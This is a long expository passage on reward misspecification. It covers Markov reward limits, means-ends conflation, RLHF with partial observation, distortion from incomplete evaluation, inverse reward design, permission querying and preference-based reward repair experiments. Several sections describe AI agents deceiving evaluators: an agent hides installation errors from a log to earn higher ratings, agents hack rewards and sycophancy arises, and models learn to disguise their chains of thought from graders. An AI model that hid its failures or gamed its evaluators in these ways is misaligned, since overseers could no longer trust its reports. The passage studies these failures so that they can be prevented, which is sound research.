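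A simple example is an agent on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever direction it picks. The four acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down. A Markov reward can't make these four better than all the others. If "always left" and "always up" are both optimal, then left and up must both be optimal actions in any square that both policies visit. A policy that goes left in one such square and up in another is then optimal too, although it breaks the rule.

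This limit is narrower than it may sound. A principal who wants one particular policy can give the agent a reward of 1 for each action that follows it and 0 for any other action. The problem arises when several policies are acceptable but mixtures of them are not. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) also points out that one of the counterexamples compares two policies that differ only in a state neither of them reaches, a difference few principals would care about.

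The problem also arises outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions, and found in nearly every setting that some sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

An efficient procedure can either find a suitable reward or show that none exists. It calculates how often each acceptable policy visits each state, does the same for policies that differ from an acceptable one by a single action, and searches for a reward under which the acceptable policies score higher. The principal has to know the environment to use this procedure. Even if a task has a suitable reward in each of two environments, there may be no single reward that works in both.

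The grid task becomes expressible if the state also records the agent's last move, because the reward can then penalise a change of direction. A state that is enough to predict the next step may therefore leave out something the principal cares about, in this case the agent's history. But a reward that depends on the whole history has far more possible inputs to learn about, so the difficulties with extra inputs return. Another option is to use several reward signals at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that for any set of deterministic policies, some collection of Markov rewards can capture it, but the principal must still specify the set.

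### Small errors in a complete reward

A reward function can have all the right inputs and be able to express the task, yet still fail because of a small error in its weights. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies one likely source of such errors. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or may dislike them but want to be healthy. An assistant that can't distinguish these motives may reward eating vegetables for its own sake, even if the person only wants to be healthy.

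Their example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. If it tries to move on, it has a small probability ε of reaching the instrumental goal, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move to the terminal goal, where the reward is a large number M. After that it returns to the common state.

We take M = 100 and ε = 0.01. The best policy always tries to move and earns ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε), or about 0.97 per step. The worst policy goes to the instrumental goal and stays there, earning −1 per step.

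The *value* of a state, V*, measures the future reward that an optimal agent can expect from there, compared with its long-run average. The instrumental goal has a low reward but a high value, because the terminal goal is one step away. A proxy *conflates* the two to degree β if, apart from a change of scale or the addition of a constant, it equals

(1 − β) · r + β · V*,

where r is the true reward. The next table uses β = 0.03 and sets the value of the common state to 0.

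| State | True reward | Value | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 97.06 | 1.94 |
| Terminal goal | 100 | 99.03 | 99.97 |

The proxy's largest error is about 3, on a scale that runs to 100. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal now earns 1.94 per step on the proxy, while one that always moves on earns about 1.00. The agent therefore stays and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible. With these numbers, any β above about 0.02 has the same effect. Marklund and colleagues prove that the agent ends up with −1 for any degree of conflation, however small, if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

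A much larger error did much less harm in the recommender, where halving the weight on well-being lowered true utility only from 20 to about 19.4. This is because the recommender's budget has a curved edge, so a small change in the weights moves the agent a small distance along it. In the three-state example, the possible ways to divide time among the states form a flat triangle, and the agent picks one of its corners. A slight change in the reward's direction can send it to a different corner. The angle between the true reward and the proxy in this example is about 1.5 degrees, measured as Karwowski and colleagues do but using only the share of time in each state.

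Standard reward learning can produce much more conflation than this. When people compare two short clips of behaviour, they may consider where each clip is likely to lead, but the usual algorithm assumes they judge only the reward earned during the clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that if the clips are single steps from the same state and the comparisons link all the states, the algorithm learns the value function instead of the reward, so β is 1. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of the two.

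They connect the example to agents that played the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* using a reward learned from people. To finish the level, an agent has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high at the top of the ladder, and the agents stayed there indefinitely. Finishing the level would have ended the game, so they would have received no further reward.

The theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever the agent can't often revisit the states with the highest reward but can easily return to others that have high value and low reward. They concede that their definition of conflation is probably too strict to fit real reward models exactly. A developer who saw an agent stuck on a ladder would correct the reward, but the agent might then get stuck at some other means to the same end.

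### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

When a reward comes from human judgement, it also depends on what people could see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses RLHF when the evaluator sees only a log, a screen or a final answer. The evaluator judges what they believe happened, but a standard reward model treats this as a judgement of what actually happened, so the agent learns to produce attempts that look good.

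Let J(π) be the average true return of policy π, and J_obs(π) the average return that the evaluator would estimate from what they see. For each attempt, the evaluator may estimate too high or too low. With Ē⁺(π) as the average overestimate and Ē⁻(π) as the average underestimate,

J_obs(π) − J(π) = Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π).

Suppose RLHF selects a policy that looks better than the best policy but is actually worse. The gap between how good a policy looks and how good it is must then be larger for the selected policy, so that policy must have either more overestimation or less underestimation than the best one. Lang and colleagues call more overestimation *deceptive inflation* when the policy also looks better. They call less underestimation *overjustification* when the policy is also truly worse, because the agent sacrifices too much true reward to make a good impression. They prove that at least one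 of the two must occur if each state always produces the same observation.

In the main example, an agent has installed graphics drivers and can now try to install a second program called CUDA. The total return is 11 if that succeeds, −4 if it fails and 1 if the agent stops after the drivers. The agent can also attempt the installation with a command that keeps error messages out of the log. If it hides a failure, the return is −4 − r, where r is how much the user minds the concealment.

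A hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping after the drivers. An evaluator who sees that log assigns probability p_H to a hidden failure and so estimates the return at 1 − p_H(5 + r). Hiding a failure gets a higher estimate than reporting it when this exceeds −4, that is, when p_H < 5/(5 + r). With r = 1, evaluators must be over 83 per cent sure that a failure was hidden before reporting gets the higher estimate. If they don't mind concealment at all (r = 0), hiding gets the higher estimate unless they are certain that a failure was hidden.

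The next table sets r = 1 and gives the average return in two situations.

| What the agent does after installing the drivers | Success 50% likely, suspicion 50%: true return | As it looks | Success 10% likely, suspicion 90%: true return | As it looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to install CUDA, errors shown | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries to install CUDA, errors hidden | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |
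| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |

In the first situation, the agent should show any errors but learns to hide them, which is called deceptive inflation. In the second, it should stop because the installation will probably fail. But stopping looks so suspicious that the agent tries anyway and lets the evaluator watch it fail, which is called overjustification. When Lang and colleagues ran ordinary RLHF with a simulated evaluator, it led to the same actions. Telling evaluators to be more suspicious can therefore replace one failure with the other.

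An attribute that evaluators don't observe can have the same effect as one the proxy doesn't mention. If the people who rate the recommender never see well-being and always assume it is 7, their ratings will train an agent to maximise A + B + C. Well-being then falls to 0 and true utility ends at 17.32, just as if the designers had left well-being out of the proxy.

### Correcting for what the evaluator believes

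If developers knew what the evaluator believed, they could apply the judgement to the behaviour the evaluator thought had occurred instead of the actual behaviour. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand hovered between a camera and a ball, and evaluators who thought it had grasped the ball gave it good ratings. A system that accounted for this mistake could have learned that grasping is good without also learning that hovering is good.

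Lang and colleagues show that some reward functions may remain indistinguishable even with unlimited feedback and a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs. For example, a successful CUDA installation looks the same whether or not the agent would have hidden an error, so the feedback reveals only an average of the two cases' values. A reward function that gives extra reward for success when the agent would have hidden errors could therefore fit all the ratings.

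Lang and colleagues tried the correction on four cases in which ordinary RLHF had led to the wrong policy, and the agent learned the best policy in three. One of these was the second situation in the table, where, according to the theory, the feedback left the reward uncertain. They attribute that success to luck. In the first situation, the agent still hid its errors.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) models an evaluator's beliefs about a limited number of features, because nobody forms explicit probabilities over everything a computer might have done. The evaluator's rating is the sum of the features they think are present, each weighted by how much they like it. Developers can recover the true reward if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough across observations to separate every combination of features that can really occur.

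The recommender's raters don't meet this condition. They always believe that well-being is 7, so their comparisons are the same whatever weight they give it. Showing them cases where well-being visibly differs would fix this. Lang and Forré suggest building the belief model from large pretrained models, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test the idea.

Another approach is to train a second model to check what the evaluator missed. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), this monitor reads the full record of what the agent did and writes a critique that points out any deception. A fixed verifier scores the critique +c for correctly exposing deception, 0 for correctly reporting none and −c for anything else. The agent's reward is the evaluator's rating minus λ times this score.

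They prove that, with a perfect verifier, the agent gains no advantage from deception in equilibrium if an honest policy is among the truly best ones and λ is large enough that the expected penalty exceeds what the agent gains from the evaluator's mistakes. The verifier can also be imperfect, provided its errors are smaller than c/2 and the penalty is still large enough. A correct critique always beats an incorrect one by at least c, so errors that small can't reverse their order.

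In experiments with language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, the method reduced deception by 26.0 per cent more than the best alternative in a role-playing test. On a simulated shopping task, it raised success without deception by 39.8 per cent over the best alternative. The gains persisted when a weaker model monitored a stronger one.

The guarantee still depends on a verifier that can recognise deception when someone points it out, and on a penalty larger than a gain that the principal can't measure directly. But the human evaluator doesn't have to read the full record.

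### Inputs that the agent learns to shape

Another drawback of giving the evaluator or monitor more inputs is that once an input affects the reward, training teaches the agent to change it in whatever way most increases the reward. The agent that installed software learned to keep errors out of the log because the log determined its rating. Stronger agents can also learn to get around a fixed monitor, so Li and colleagues keep training theirs alongside the agent.

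The problem is particularly awkward for a language model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it acts or answers. This text may reveal a plan to cheat, which is a reason to show it to whatever assigns the reward. But if the reward penalises bad plans in the text, the model can avoid the penalty by giving up the plans or by no longer writing them down. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (OpenAI, September 2026) describes hiding chains of thought from automated graders during reinforcement learning. A grader that can't read the reasoning will miss misconduct that shows up only there, but the model also has less reason to disguise its reasoning from people who read it for other purposes.

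## How much must the principal know and specify?

Both remedies let the principal write a short objective, but the theorems behind them assume somebody knows much more than the objective contains. The next table lists the requirements when there are L attributes and an objective can include J of them.

| Method | What the principal writes | What somebody must also know |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed proxy | J attributes, once | Nothing more |
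| Revision with an efficient agent | J attributes at a time | How the sensitivities of all L attributes compare in each new state |
| Freeze | J attributes, once | Whether any of the other L − J attributes has changed |
| Revision with a freeze | Two attributes at a time | Which of the L attributes are most and least sensitive in each new state, and whether any of the other L − 2 has changed |

In every row, the principal must also weigh the mentioned attributes correctly against each other.

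The designers of the recommender left community well-being out of their proxy because it is hard to measure. If they switch to revision, they need to know the sensitivity of well-being at every check. In this example, that sensitivity depends on the current level of well-being, so they have to measure it anyway.

### A principal who could measure everything

Neth's main objection to changing the proxy over time is that it requires the principal to know too much. Any attribute may have to enter the proxy at some point, so the principal must be able to measure all of them. Calculating the attributes' sensitivities also requires measuring true utility. People use proxies because they can't make these measurements, so a principal who could make them would have little need for a proxy. Neth adds that holding an attribute constant requires being able to measure it. Optimising several proxies at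 once doesn't solve the problem either, since all of them may omit the same attribute.

Neth's objection that compactness excludes utility functions with a lower limit also applies to the result for revision with a freeze, but it matters less here. By the chain rule, replacing true utility with an S-shaped function of it multiplies every sensitivity in a given state by the same positive number. The order of the attributes doesn't change, so the principal names the same ones and the agent passes through the same states.

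Revision requires only the order of the sensitivities, which suggests a reply to the objection about measurement. A principal may be able to judge that order without a formula for true utility. For example, a designer might be confident that moving a little attention from diversity to revenue would improve the current platform, without knowing how to score every possible platform.

The principal has to make far fewer of these local judgements than specifying a full utility function would take. With ten possible levels for each attribute, four attributes give 10,000 states to rank, and a thousand attributes give 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Finding the most and least sensitive of a thousand attributes takes at most 1,498 pairwise comparisons. If utility and cost are both separable, an attribute's sensitivity doesn't change while it is frozen, so the principal can sort the whole list once, with about 9,000 comparisons,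 and then needs only about ten more after each revision. Without separability, a change in one attribute can reorder the others, and repeating the search for each of 500 revisions would take about 750,000 comparisons.

The principal also has to answer the right question. In the recommender, all four attributes have the same weight in true utility, so a designer who is asked which one matters most can only say that they matter equally. The attributes differ in sensitivity only because each requires a different amount of attention. The useful question is whether to move a minute of attention from one attribute to another, and answering it well requires some knowledge of what that minute would achieve for each.

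A ranking also does not supply the proxy itself. When the agent optimises revenue plus diversity under a freeze, it moves revenue from 1 to 5 and diversity from 7 to 5. The principal must know how to trade one against the other over that whole range, or keep answering questions along the way.

A freeze makes mistakes in the ranking less harmful. Suppose the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7) and the designers wrongly name diversity and well-being as the attributes to increase. Under a freeze, the agent can't improve on the starting state, so it changes nothing. Without a freeze, it can take the remaining attention from revenue and engagement quality, and true utility falls from 16 to 14.14. A freeze therefore requires less knowledge from the principal but relies on the agent's ability to detect change.

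The reply therefore rebuts the claim that revision requires a global utility function. It doesn't help with attributes that nobody can observe, or that the principal has forgotten and so never compares with anything.

### Effort moves to what the evaluation covers

Jiacheng Wang and Jinbin Huang apply Holmström and Milgrom's result about effort and measurable tasks to AI in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*.

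In Wang and Huang's model, the quality of an agent's work has N dimensions, and the evaluation covers K of them. The agent divides a limited budget of effort among all N, with diminishing returns in each. Dimension i has weight wᵢ for the principal, and the evaluation rewards it with weight rᵢ if it covers it. The agent behaves as if it gave each dimension an *effective weight*:

- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation covers the dimension
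- (1 − λ)wᵢ if it doesn't

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour, as opposed to the principal's aims, which the agent has partly absorbed. Developers could estimate λ by comparing the agent's behaviour with and without evaluation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's agent corresponds to λ = 1, so it gives no weight to unmentioned attributes.

By Proposition 1, an agent with an incomplete evaluation puts less effort than the principal would want into every dimension the evaluation misses, provided that both would put some effort into every dimension. True value also ends up below the best attainable. The proof uses the ratio of each dimension's effective weight to its true weight, called the *distortion index* Dᵢ. This ratio is 1 − λ for every dimension the evaluation misses and higher for every dimension it covers, so effort moves towards the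 covered dimensions.

The recommender fits this model if effort is attention, because each attribute's level is the square root of the attention it receives. If the evaluation covers revenue and engagement quality with the correct weights and λ is 1/2, the effective weights are 1, 1, 1/2 and 1/2, and the agent ends at (6.32, 6.32, 3.16, 3.16), where true utility is 18.97. With λ at 0.9, true utility ends at 15.48, below the starting value of 16. The same incomplete evaluation does much less harm when the agent partly shares the principal's aims.

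Wang and Huang argue that developers can calculate the distortion index before they deploy a system. Developers can get rᵢ from the gradients of a reward model and estimate wᵢ by surveying experts or users. For example, if human raters reward pleasing answers too heavily compared with accurate ones, the index predicts *sycophancy*, in which a model tells users what they want to hear.

The index is less informative than this suggests. Wang and Huang claim that the agent puts too much effort into any covered dimension whose index is above 1, but it can put too little into that dimension if another has a much higher index. In the recommender with λ = 1/2, for example, reward weights of 1.2 for revenue and 5 for engagement quality give revenue an index of 1.1, yet revenue ends at 3.36, below its best value of 5. All the dimensions that the evaluation omits also have the same index, so it can't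 show which omission is the most serious. Calculating the index also requires a list of all N dimensions, which a principal who has forgotten some of them doesn't have.

### Does coverage fall as agents get more tools?

Wang and Huang's Proposition 2 concerns agents that use tools, such as a search engine or a code interpreter. They assume that each tool adds a dimension of quality, and that a fixed fraction α of all pairs of tools adds another, because an agent can use each tool correctly and still combine them badly. With T tools,

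N(T) ≥ T + α · T(T − 1)/2.

Evaluating each dimension uses at least c of the budget C(T), so the budget covers at most C(T)/c dimensions. If the budget grows more slowly than T², the share of dimensions covered falls towards zero as the number of tools, T, grows.

This result follows from the two growth rates, which Wang and Huang support with arguments rather than data. They compare tools to software modules, where the number of possible connections grows quadratically. But if each tool interacts with at most ten others, however many tools are added, the number of dimensions grows only in proportion to the number of tools, T. A budget that grows at the same rate can then keep coverage constant.

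On budgets, they argue that connecting each new tool costs about the same, while testing it with every existing tool costs more as the number of tools grows. This is plausible when people design the tests one by one, but less so if automation makes each test cheaper.

Coverage may also start to decline only when there are many tools. If one pair of tools in ten interacts and the budget covers ten dimensions per tool, coverage can be complete up to 181 tools and is still about 20 per cent with 1,000. But if every pair interacts and the budget covers one dimension per tool, coverage is at most 18 per cent with 10 tools and 2 per cent with 100.

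Lower coverage doesn't always mean a larger loss, either. Wang and Huang infer from Proposition 1 that distortion grows as coverage falls, but Proposition 1 proves only that some loss occurs. A recommender might have many equally important attributes, λ = 1/2 and correct weights on whatever the evaluation covers. Its loss is then largest when the evaluation covers a third of the attributes, at about 5.7 per cent of the best attainable utility. When the evaluation covers 1 per cent of them, the loss is only about 0.5 per cent, because the recommender weighs almost everything in the right proportions.

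The result is very different if the evaluation concentrates a fixed total of reward on fewer attributes. If the covered 1 per cent of attributes receives all the reward weight that would have gone to the full list, the loss is about 80 per cent. Proposition 2 is therefore a reason to worry about tool-using agents under strong pressure from narrow tests, but it doesn't establish that harm must grow with the number of tools.

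Coverage depends on which qualities affect the evaluator's score, not on how many numbers the evaluator reports. Wang and Huang argue that giving each piece of work a single overall score doesn't avoid the problem, because that score is only one dimension of feedback, so K = 1. But the principal's true utility is also a single number, and it depends on everything the principal cares about.

### Why principals leave gaps on purpose

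Neth asks why a principal who can measure everything would use a proxy. One possible answer, from the economics of contracts, is that writing everything down takes a lot of work. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare real contracts with a *complete contingent contract*, which would specify the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Even a simple promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday is incomplete, because it doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or peas that arrive rotten.

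People leave such gaps for different reasons, and the reason affects which remedy helps. Sometimes nobody thought of the hurricane. Revision then helps only after somebody notices the problem, while a freeze can protect an attribute nobody has thought about, provided the agent can detect it. In other cases, the parties know about a risk but decide that a clause isn't worth drafting. Revision suits these cases well, because the parties can write the clause if the risk becomes serious.

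A court may also be unable to verify whether a condition holds. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare this with a reward that no known training method can teach. Rewriting the objective won't help in that case. Finally, parties who plan to renegotiate may leave gaps even when they could write a complete contract, because they expect to know more later.

Revision can be better than writing a complete objective when specifying attributes takes effort. Suppose specifying each attribute in the recommender's objective reduces true utility by c units, and checks don't reduce it. A complete objective then yields 20 − 4c. Revision with an efficient agent and two attributes yields at least 19.37 − 2c, which is more if c is above about 0.32. But the designers save no effort if working out which attributes are most sensitive takes as much work as specifying them all.

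Human contracts also rely on law and custom to fill their gaps. If a contract doesn't mention hurricanes, for example, a court may decide what the parties would have agreed to had they considered one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI systems that can similarly fill gaps in their objectives. A freeze acts as a crude implied term, since it adds "and change nothing else" to every objective.

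### Treating the objective as evidence

A more flexible approach is for the agent to work out what the principal probably meant. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that treats the reward function it receives as evidence about the true one. In the paper's example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her training maps contain no lava, so she doesn't think to penalise it. The robot then encounters lava on a new map.

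The method assumes that designers tend to choose reward functions that work well in the training environment:

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w* · φ(ξ)]).

Here w̃ stands for the weights Alice wrote down, w* for the true weights and M̃ for the training environment. ξ is the route the robot takes when it optimises w̃ in M̃, and φ(ξ) lists the route's features, such as the number of grass squares. β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each possible w* given w̃.

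For example, suppose each step has a reward of −1 and the true weight on a lava square is −10, 0 or +10, with equal probability. No training route touches lava, so Alice's choice is equally likely under all three weights, and each weight still has a probability of one-third. On the new map, the robot can take a 6-step route with two steps on lava or a 10-step route around it.

| True weight on lava | Score of the short route | Score of the long route |
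|---|---|---|
| −10 | −26 | −10 |
| 0 | −6 | −10 |
| +10 | 14 | −10 |
| Average | −6 | −10 |
| Worst case | −26 | −10 |

A robot that takes Alice's reward literally gives lava no weight and crosses it. A robot that accounts for uncertainty about the reward but maximises the average score also crosses it. The robot goes around only if it also plans for the worst case, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it do. They acknowledge that the same caution would make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

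The robot in effect freezes the attributes whose value its training left open, but can still change the others. Like an actual freeze, this requires a baseline. If the baseline is the robot's starting state, the robot will tend to stay put when it is very uncertain. In preliminary tests, the average features of the training routes worked best as the baseline.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated maps where about 5 per cent of the squares were lava. A robot using the method avoided lava more reliably than one that took the reward literally, even when both had only 50 raw measurements of each square and no lava detector. The task was harder when the reward depended on a classifier trained to recognise only dirt, grass and target, because it could misclassify lava as the target.

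Alice has less to specify with this method, but the robot still needs a set of candidate reward functions that includes something close to the true one. It also needs a realistic model of the mistakes she makes, and the tested version assumes that those mistakes aren't systematic. A designer who repeatedly overlooks the same kind of harm would violate that assumption.

### Choosing what to ask

Uncertainty also gives the agent a reason to ask questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that buys flights. Its user, again called Alice, would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid a red-eye flight (one with an overnight leg). When her reward counts only price, the agent picks a $6 flight with a stop. She adds a penalty for stops, and the agent correctly picks a nonstop flight for $7. She never notices that she forgot red-eye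 flights, because the agent hasn't wrongly picked one.

Ordinary inverse reward design can't recover the missing preference, because Alice's final reward shows only that the $7 flight is the best one available. In the active version, she chooses between two reward functions, one that would lead the agent to buy a $6 red-eye and one that would lead it to buy an $8 daytime flight. Both flights are worse than the $7 one, but when she chooses the second reward function, the agent learns that she would pay more to avoid a red-eye.

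The agent selects questions by expected information gain, so it looks for one whose answer it can't predict but Alice would be fairly sure of. She answers either by choosing from a short list of reward functions or by setting the weights of a few features while the agent fixes the rest.

Each experiment used 20 questions, in either a flight-buying task or a small gridworld, both with 20 features. In most experiments, the agent started with a million candidate reward functions. Identifying one of a million from yes-or-no answers alone takes at least 20 answers, so 20 questions is a modest number. In a separate test with 10,000 candidates, short lists chosen at random gave better results on new problems than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five questions, and lists chosen to be informative did better still.

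These counts may be optimistic, because a formula supplied the answers instead of people. As Mindermann and colleagues point out, the method also can't learn the weight of a feature that never appears in training. It could learn about red-eye flights because they were among the options and the agent already recorded them as a feature, but it couldn't have asked Alice about lava using maps that had none.

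### Asking for permission

A principal may find it easier to say which features the agent may change than how much each is worth. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) divides features into those the agent knows it may change, those it knows it must not change and those it is unsure about. The agent leaves the uncertain features unchanged until the user permits it to change them.

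In their example, an agent has to turn off a switch. The fastest route dirties a carpet. Other routes go through a closed door, and the agent can shorten them by moving one of two boxes. A third box and another door are irrelevant, because no optimal route would change them, whatever the user permitted. The agent discards such irrelevant features before it asks the user anything, and it can skip planning for 11 of the 16 combinations of the four relevant features.

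If the agent can ask only one question, about at most k features, it chooses the question with the smallest *maximum regret*, which is the most it could lose compared with asking about some other set of k features. Suppose the agent needs 10 steps over the carpet, 14 or 16 through the door if it moves a box, 20 through the door without moving a box, and 30 by a detour it already knows is safe.

| What the agent asks about | Worst case | Maximum regret |
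|---|---|---|
| Carpet | The user forbids the carpet but would have allowed the door | 10 steps |
| Door | The user forbids the door but would have allowed the carpet | 20 steps |
| Carpet and door | The user forbids the carpet but would have allowed the door and the better box | 6 steps |

The agent should therefore ask about the carpet if it can ask about one feature, and about the carpet and the door if it can ask about two. The bound compares the result with what the agent could have achieved by asking about other features, up to the same number, not with what it could have achieved by knowing all the user's wishes. If the user would forbid the carpet but allow the door and the better box, an agent that asks only about the carpet takes 30 steps when 14 would have been acceptable. Its regret is still only 10, because no other question about a single feature would have let it take fewer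 than 20 steps.

Asking questions to reduce regret is an older idea. In the experiments in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), policies that minimised maximum regret did much better than policies that maximised the worst-case score. Inverse reward design uses the latter kind of caution. With regret-based elicitation, the user can stop answering once the maximum regret is low enough.

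Permission is easy to give but doesn't specify how much the agent may change something. If the recommender's designers allow the agent to reduce diversity, an agent that optimises revenue plus engagement quality will reduce it to 0. If they also let the agent change well-being, the freeze no longer protects anything. Zhang and colleagues mention limited permissions, such as moving a box only a short distance, but these require the user to specify more.

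Sometimes the agent can't complete its task without a change it is unsure about. In a 2020 follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh look for the fewest questions the agent can ask to either find a safe policy or prove that none exists. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) considers agents that don't know which side effects matter, and proposes that they learn from user feedback or that people change the environment to prevent the harm.

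Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, uses uncertainty without asking the principal anything more during the task. The agent keeps several estimates of each action's value and compares ratings from several annotators. It gives less weight to rewards where the estimates differ from one another or the annotators disagree. Singha reports up to 93.6 per cent fewer incidents of reward hacking in gridworlds with simulated annotators. The method assumes that errors in the reward are largest where there is most disagreement. That is doubtful for omissions, because annotators who have all forgotten well-being may give the same ratings to a platform that destroys it.

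## What do experiments on simulated control tasks show?

Researchers mostly test revised rewards in simulations where they know the true reward. They hide it from the agent during training, then use it to measure how well the agent did. In these tests, revision works best when the feedback compares the agent's behaviour with behaviour the current reward wouldn't produce, and when the feedback reflects the attributes that reward leaves out.

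### Reward models without fresh feedback

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used RLHF to train agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without access to the true reward. People compared pairs of clips of the agent's behavior, each one to two seconds long. The reward model and the agent learned at the same time, so the agent supplied new clips to compare as it improved. Contractors took three to five seconds over a typical pair, and 15 minutes to five hours of feedback was enough for most of the tasks.

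Feedback had to continue during training. When Christiano and colleagues gathered comparisons of clips only at the start, some agents in the game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. The early clips showed clumsy play and so gave the reward model little information about the situations a better player would reach.

In 2018, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues froze reward models they had already trained for Atari games and used them to train new agents. In some games, the agents exploited errors in the frozen model, so they scored highly on it but played badly.

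To help, new feedback also has to be about the right behaviour. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and asked people about the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most. This made performance worse in some tasks, possibly because models fitted to the same clips can share an error, just as annotators can all forget the same attribute.

### Repairing a reward that somebody has written

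Christiano and colleagues learned the whole reward from comparisons. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) instead start from a proxy reward that a person has written and learn only what to add to it. Their method, *Preference-Based Reward Repair* (PBRR), also needs a *reference policy*, an existing way of doing the task, such as a policy that imitates a few human demonstrations. Each round has four steps.

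1. Train an agent on the current reward.
2. Collect k runs from this agent and k from the reference policy, and ask the principal to compare each of the agent's runs with each of the reference policy's. This gives k² comparisons.
3. Fit a correction g, a neural network, to all the comparisons collected so far.
4. Add the correction to the original proxy to get the reward for the next round:

r̂ₜ₊₁(s, a, s′) = r̂_proxy(s, a, s′) + gₜ(s, a, s′).

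Here s is a state, a is the action taken in it, and s′ is the next state. The correction can therefore depend on parts of the state that the written proxy leaves out.

PBRR assumes that the principal prefers run τ₁ to run τ₂ with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−[r(τ₁) − r(τ₂)])),

where r(τ) is the total discounted reward of a run. This is the standard *Bradley–Terry* model, in which people nearly always pick the better of two very different runs but often make mistakes when the runs are close in value. An ordinary preference loss, L_pref, measures how badly a reward predicts the principal's choices under this model. PBRR adds two terms to it:

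L(g) = L_pref(r̂_proxy + g) + λ₁ · L⁺ + λ₂ · L⁻.

- L⁺ is the average of g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)² over the pairs that the original proxy ranks as the principal does. It discourages any correction to these runs.
- L⁻ is the average of g(τ)² over the preferred runs in the remaining pairs. It discourages any correction to the better run, so the correction has to lower the score of the worse one.

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink as agreeing pairs accumulate, so with enough data the ordinary loss dominates.

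A small example shows why the extra terms matter. Suppose the agent has four options and the reference policy always picks option 3.

| Option | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 (reference) | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 8 | 9 |

The agent picks option 1, and the principal says that option 3 is better. The ordinary loss can fit this answer by raising option 3's score above 10, in which case the agent copies the reference policy and gets a true value of 5. L⁻ favours lowering option 1's score below 3 instead. Option 4 then has the highest score, and the agent gets a true value of 9 after one comparison. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that in a problem like this with n options, comparing random pairs would take n/2 comparisons on average to find the same error.

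The example also shows how PBRR can get stuck. If option 2 had a true value of 12, the agent would still settle on option 4. The principal would prefer option 4 to the reference, the original proxy would also rank it higher, and no later comparison would involve option 2.

### Four tests of reward repair

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on four simulated tasks. Pan and colleagues had used versions of the traffic and epidemic tasks in their work on misspecified rewards.

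| Task | Error in the original proxy | Reference policy | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set lockdown rules in an epidemic | Omits the political cost, so the agent keeps strict lockdowns even when infections are low | Imitates strategies that governments used | 6,241 |
| Give insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes | Puts the cost of treatment ahead of the patient's health | Imitates a few runs of a simple controller | 1,521 |
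| Steer automated cars as they join a motorway | Rewards average speed, so the cars block the slip road to keep the motorway fast | Imitates a standard model of human driving | 361 |
| Water tomatoes in a gridworld | Gives reward at a sprinkler that only makes tomatoes look watered | Waters only some of the tomatoes | 361 |

The experiments compared PBRR with several alternatives. One learned a reward from scratch, as Christiano and colleagues did. Another was *residual reward modelling*, which Cao and colleagues introduced in 2025. Like PBRR, it adds a learned correction to a written proxy, but it uses the ordinary preference loss and compares runs of the current agent with one another. The others penalised the agent for straying from the reference policy while it optimised the original proxy, a corrected proxy or a reward learned from scratch. The experimenters used the true reward to choose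 the form and strength of this penalty, which gave those methods an advantage over PBRR.

The main results average three training runs per method. After two rounds of comparisons, PBRR did much better than every alternative in three tasks and matched learning from scratch in the traffic task. By the end, it had matched or beaten every alternative in all four tasks. It also beat the reference policy in each one.

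Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then repeated the comparison with nine training runs per method and averaged the middle five. PBRR significantly outperformed every alternative in at least one round in each task except traffic. This is a lenient standard, because many rounds give a method many chances to meet it. But after the first round of comparisons, no alternative significantly outperformed PBRR in any round of any task.

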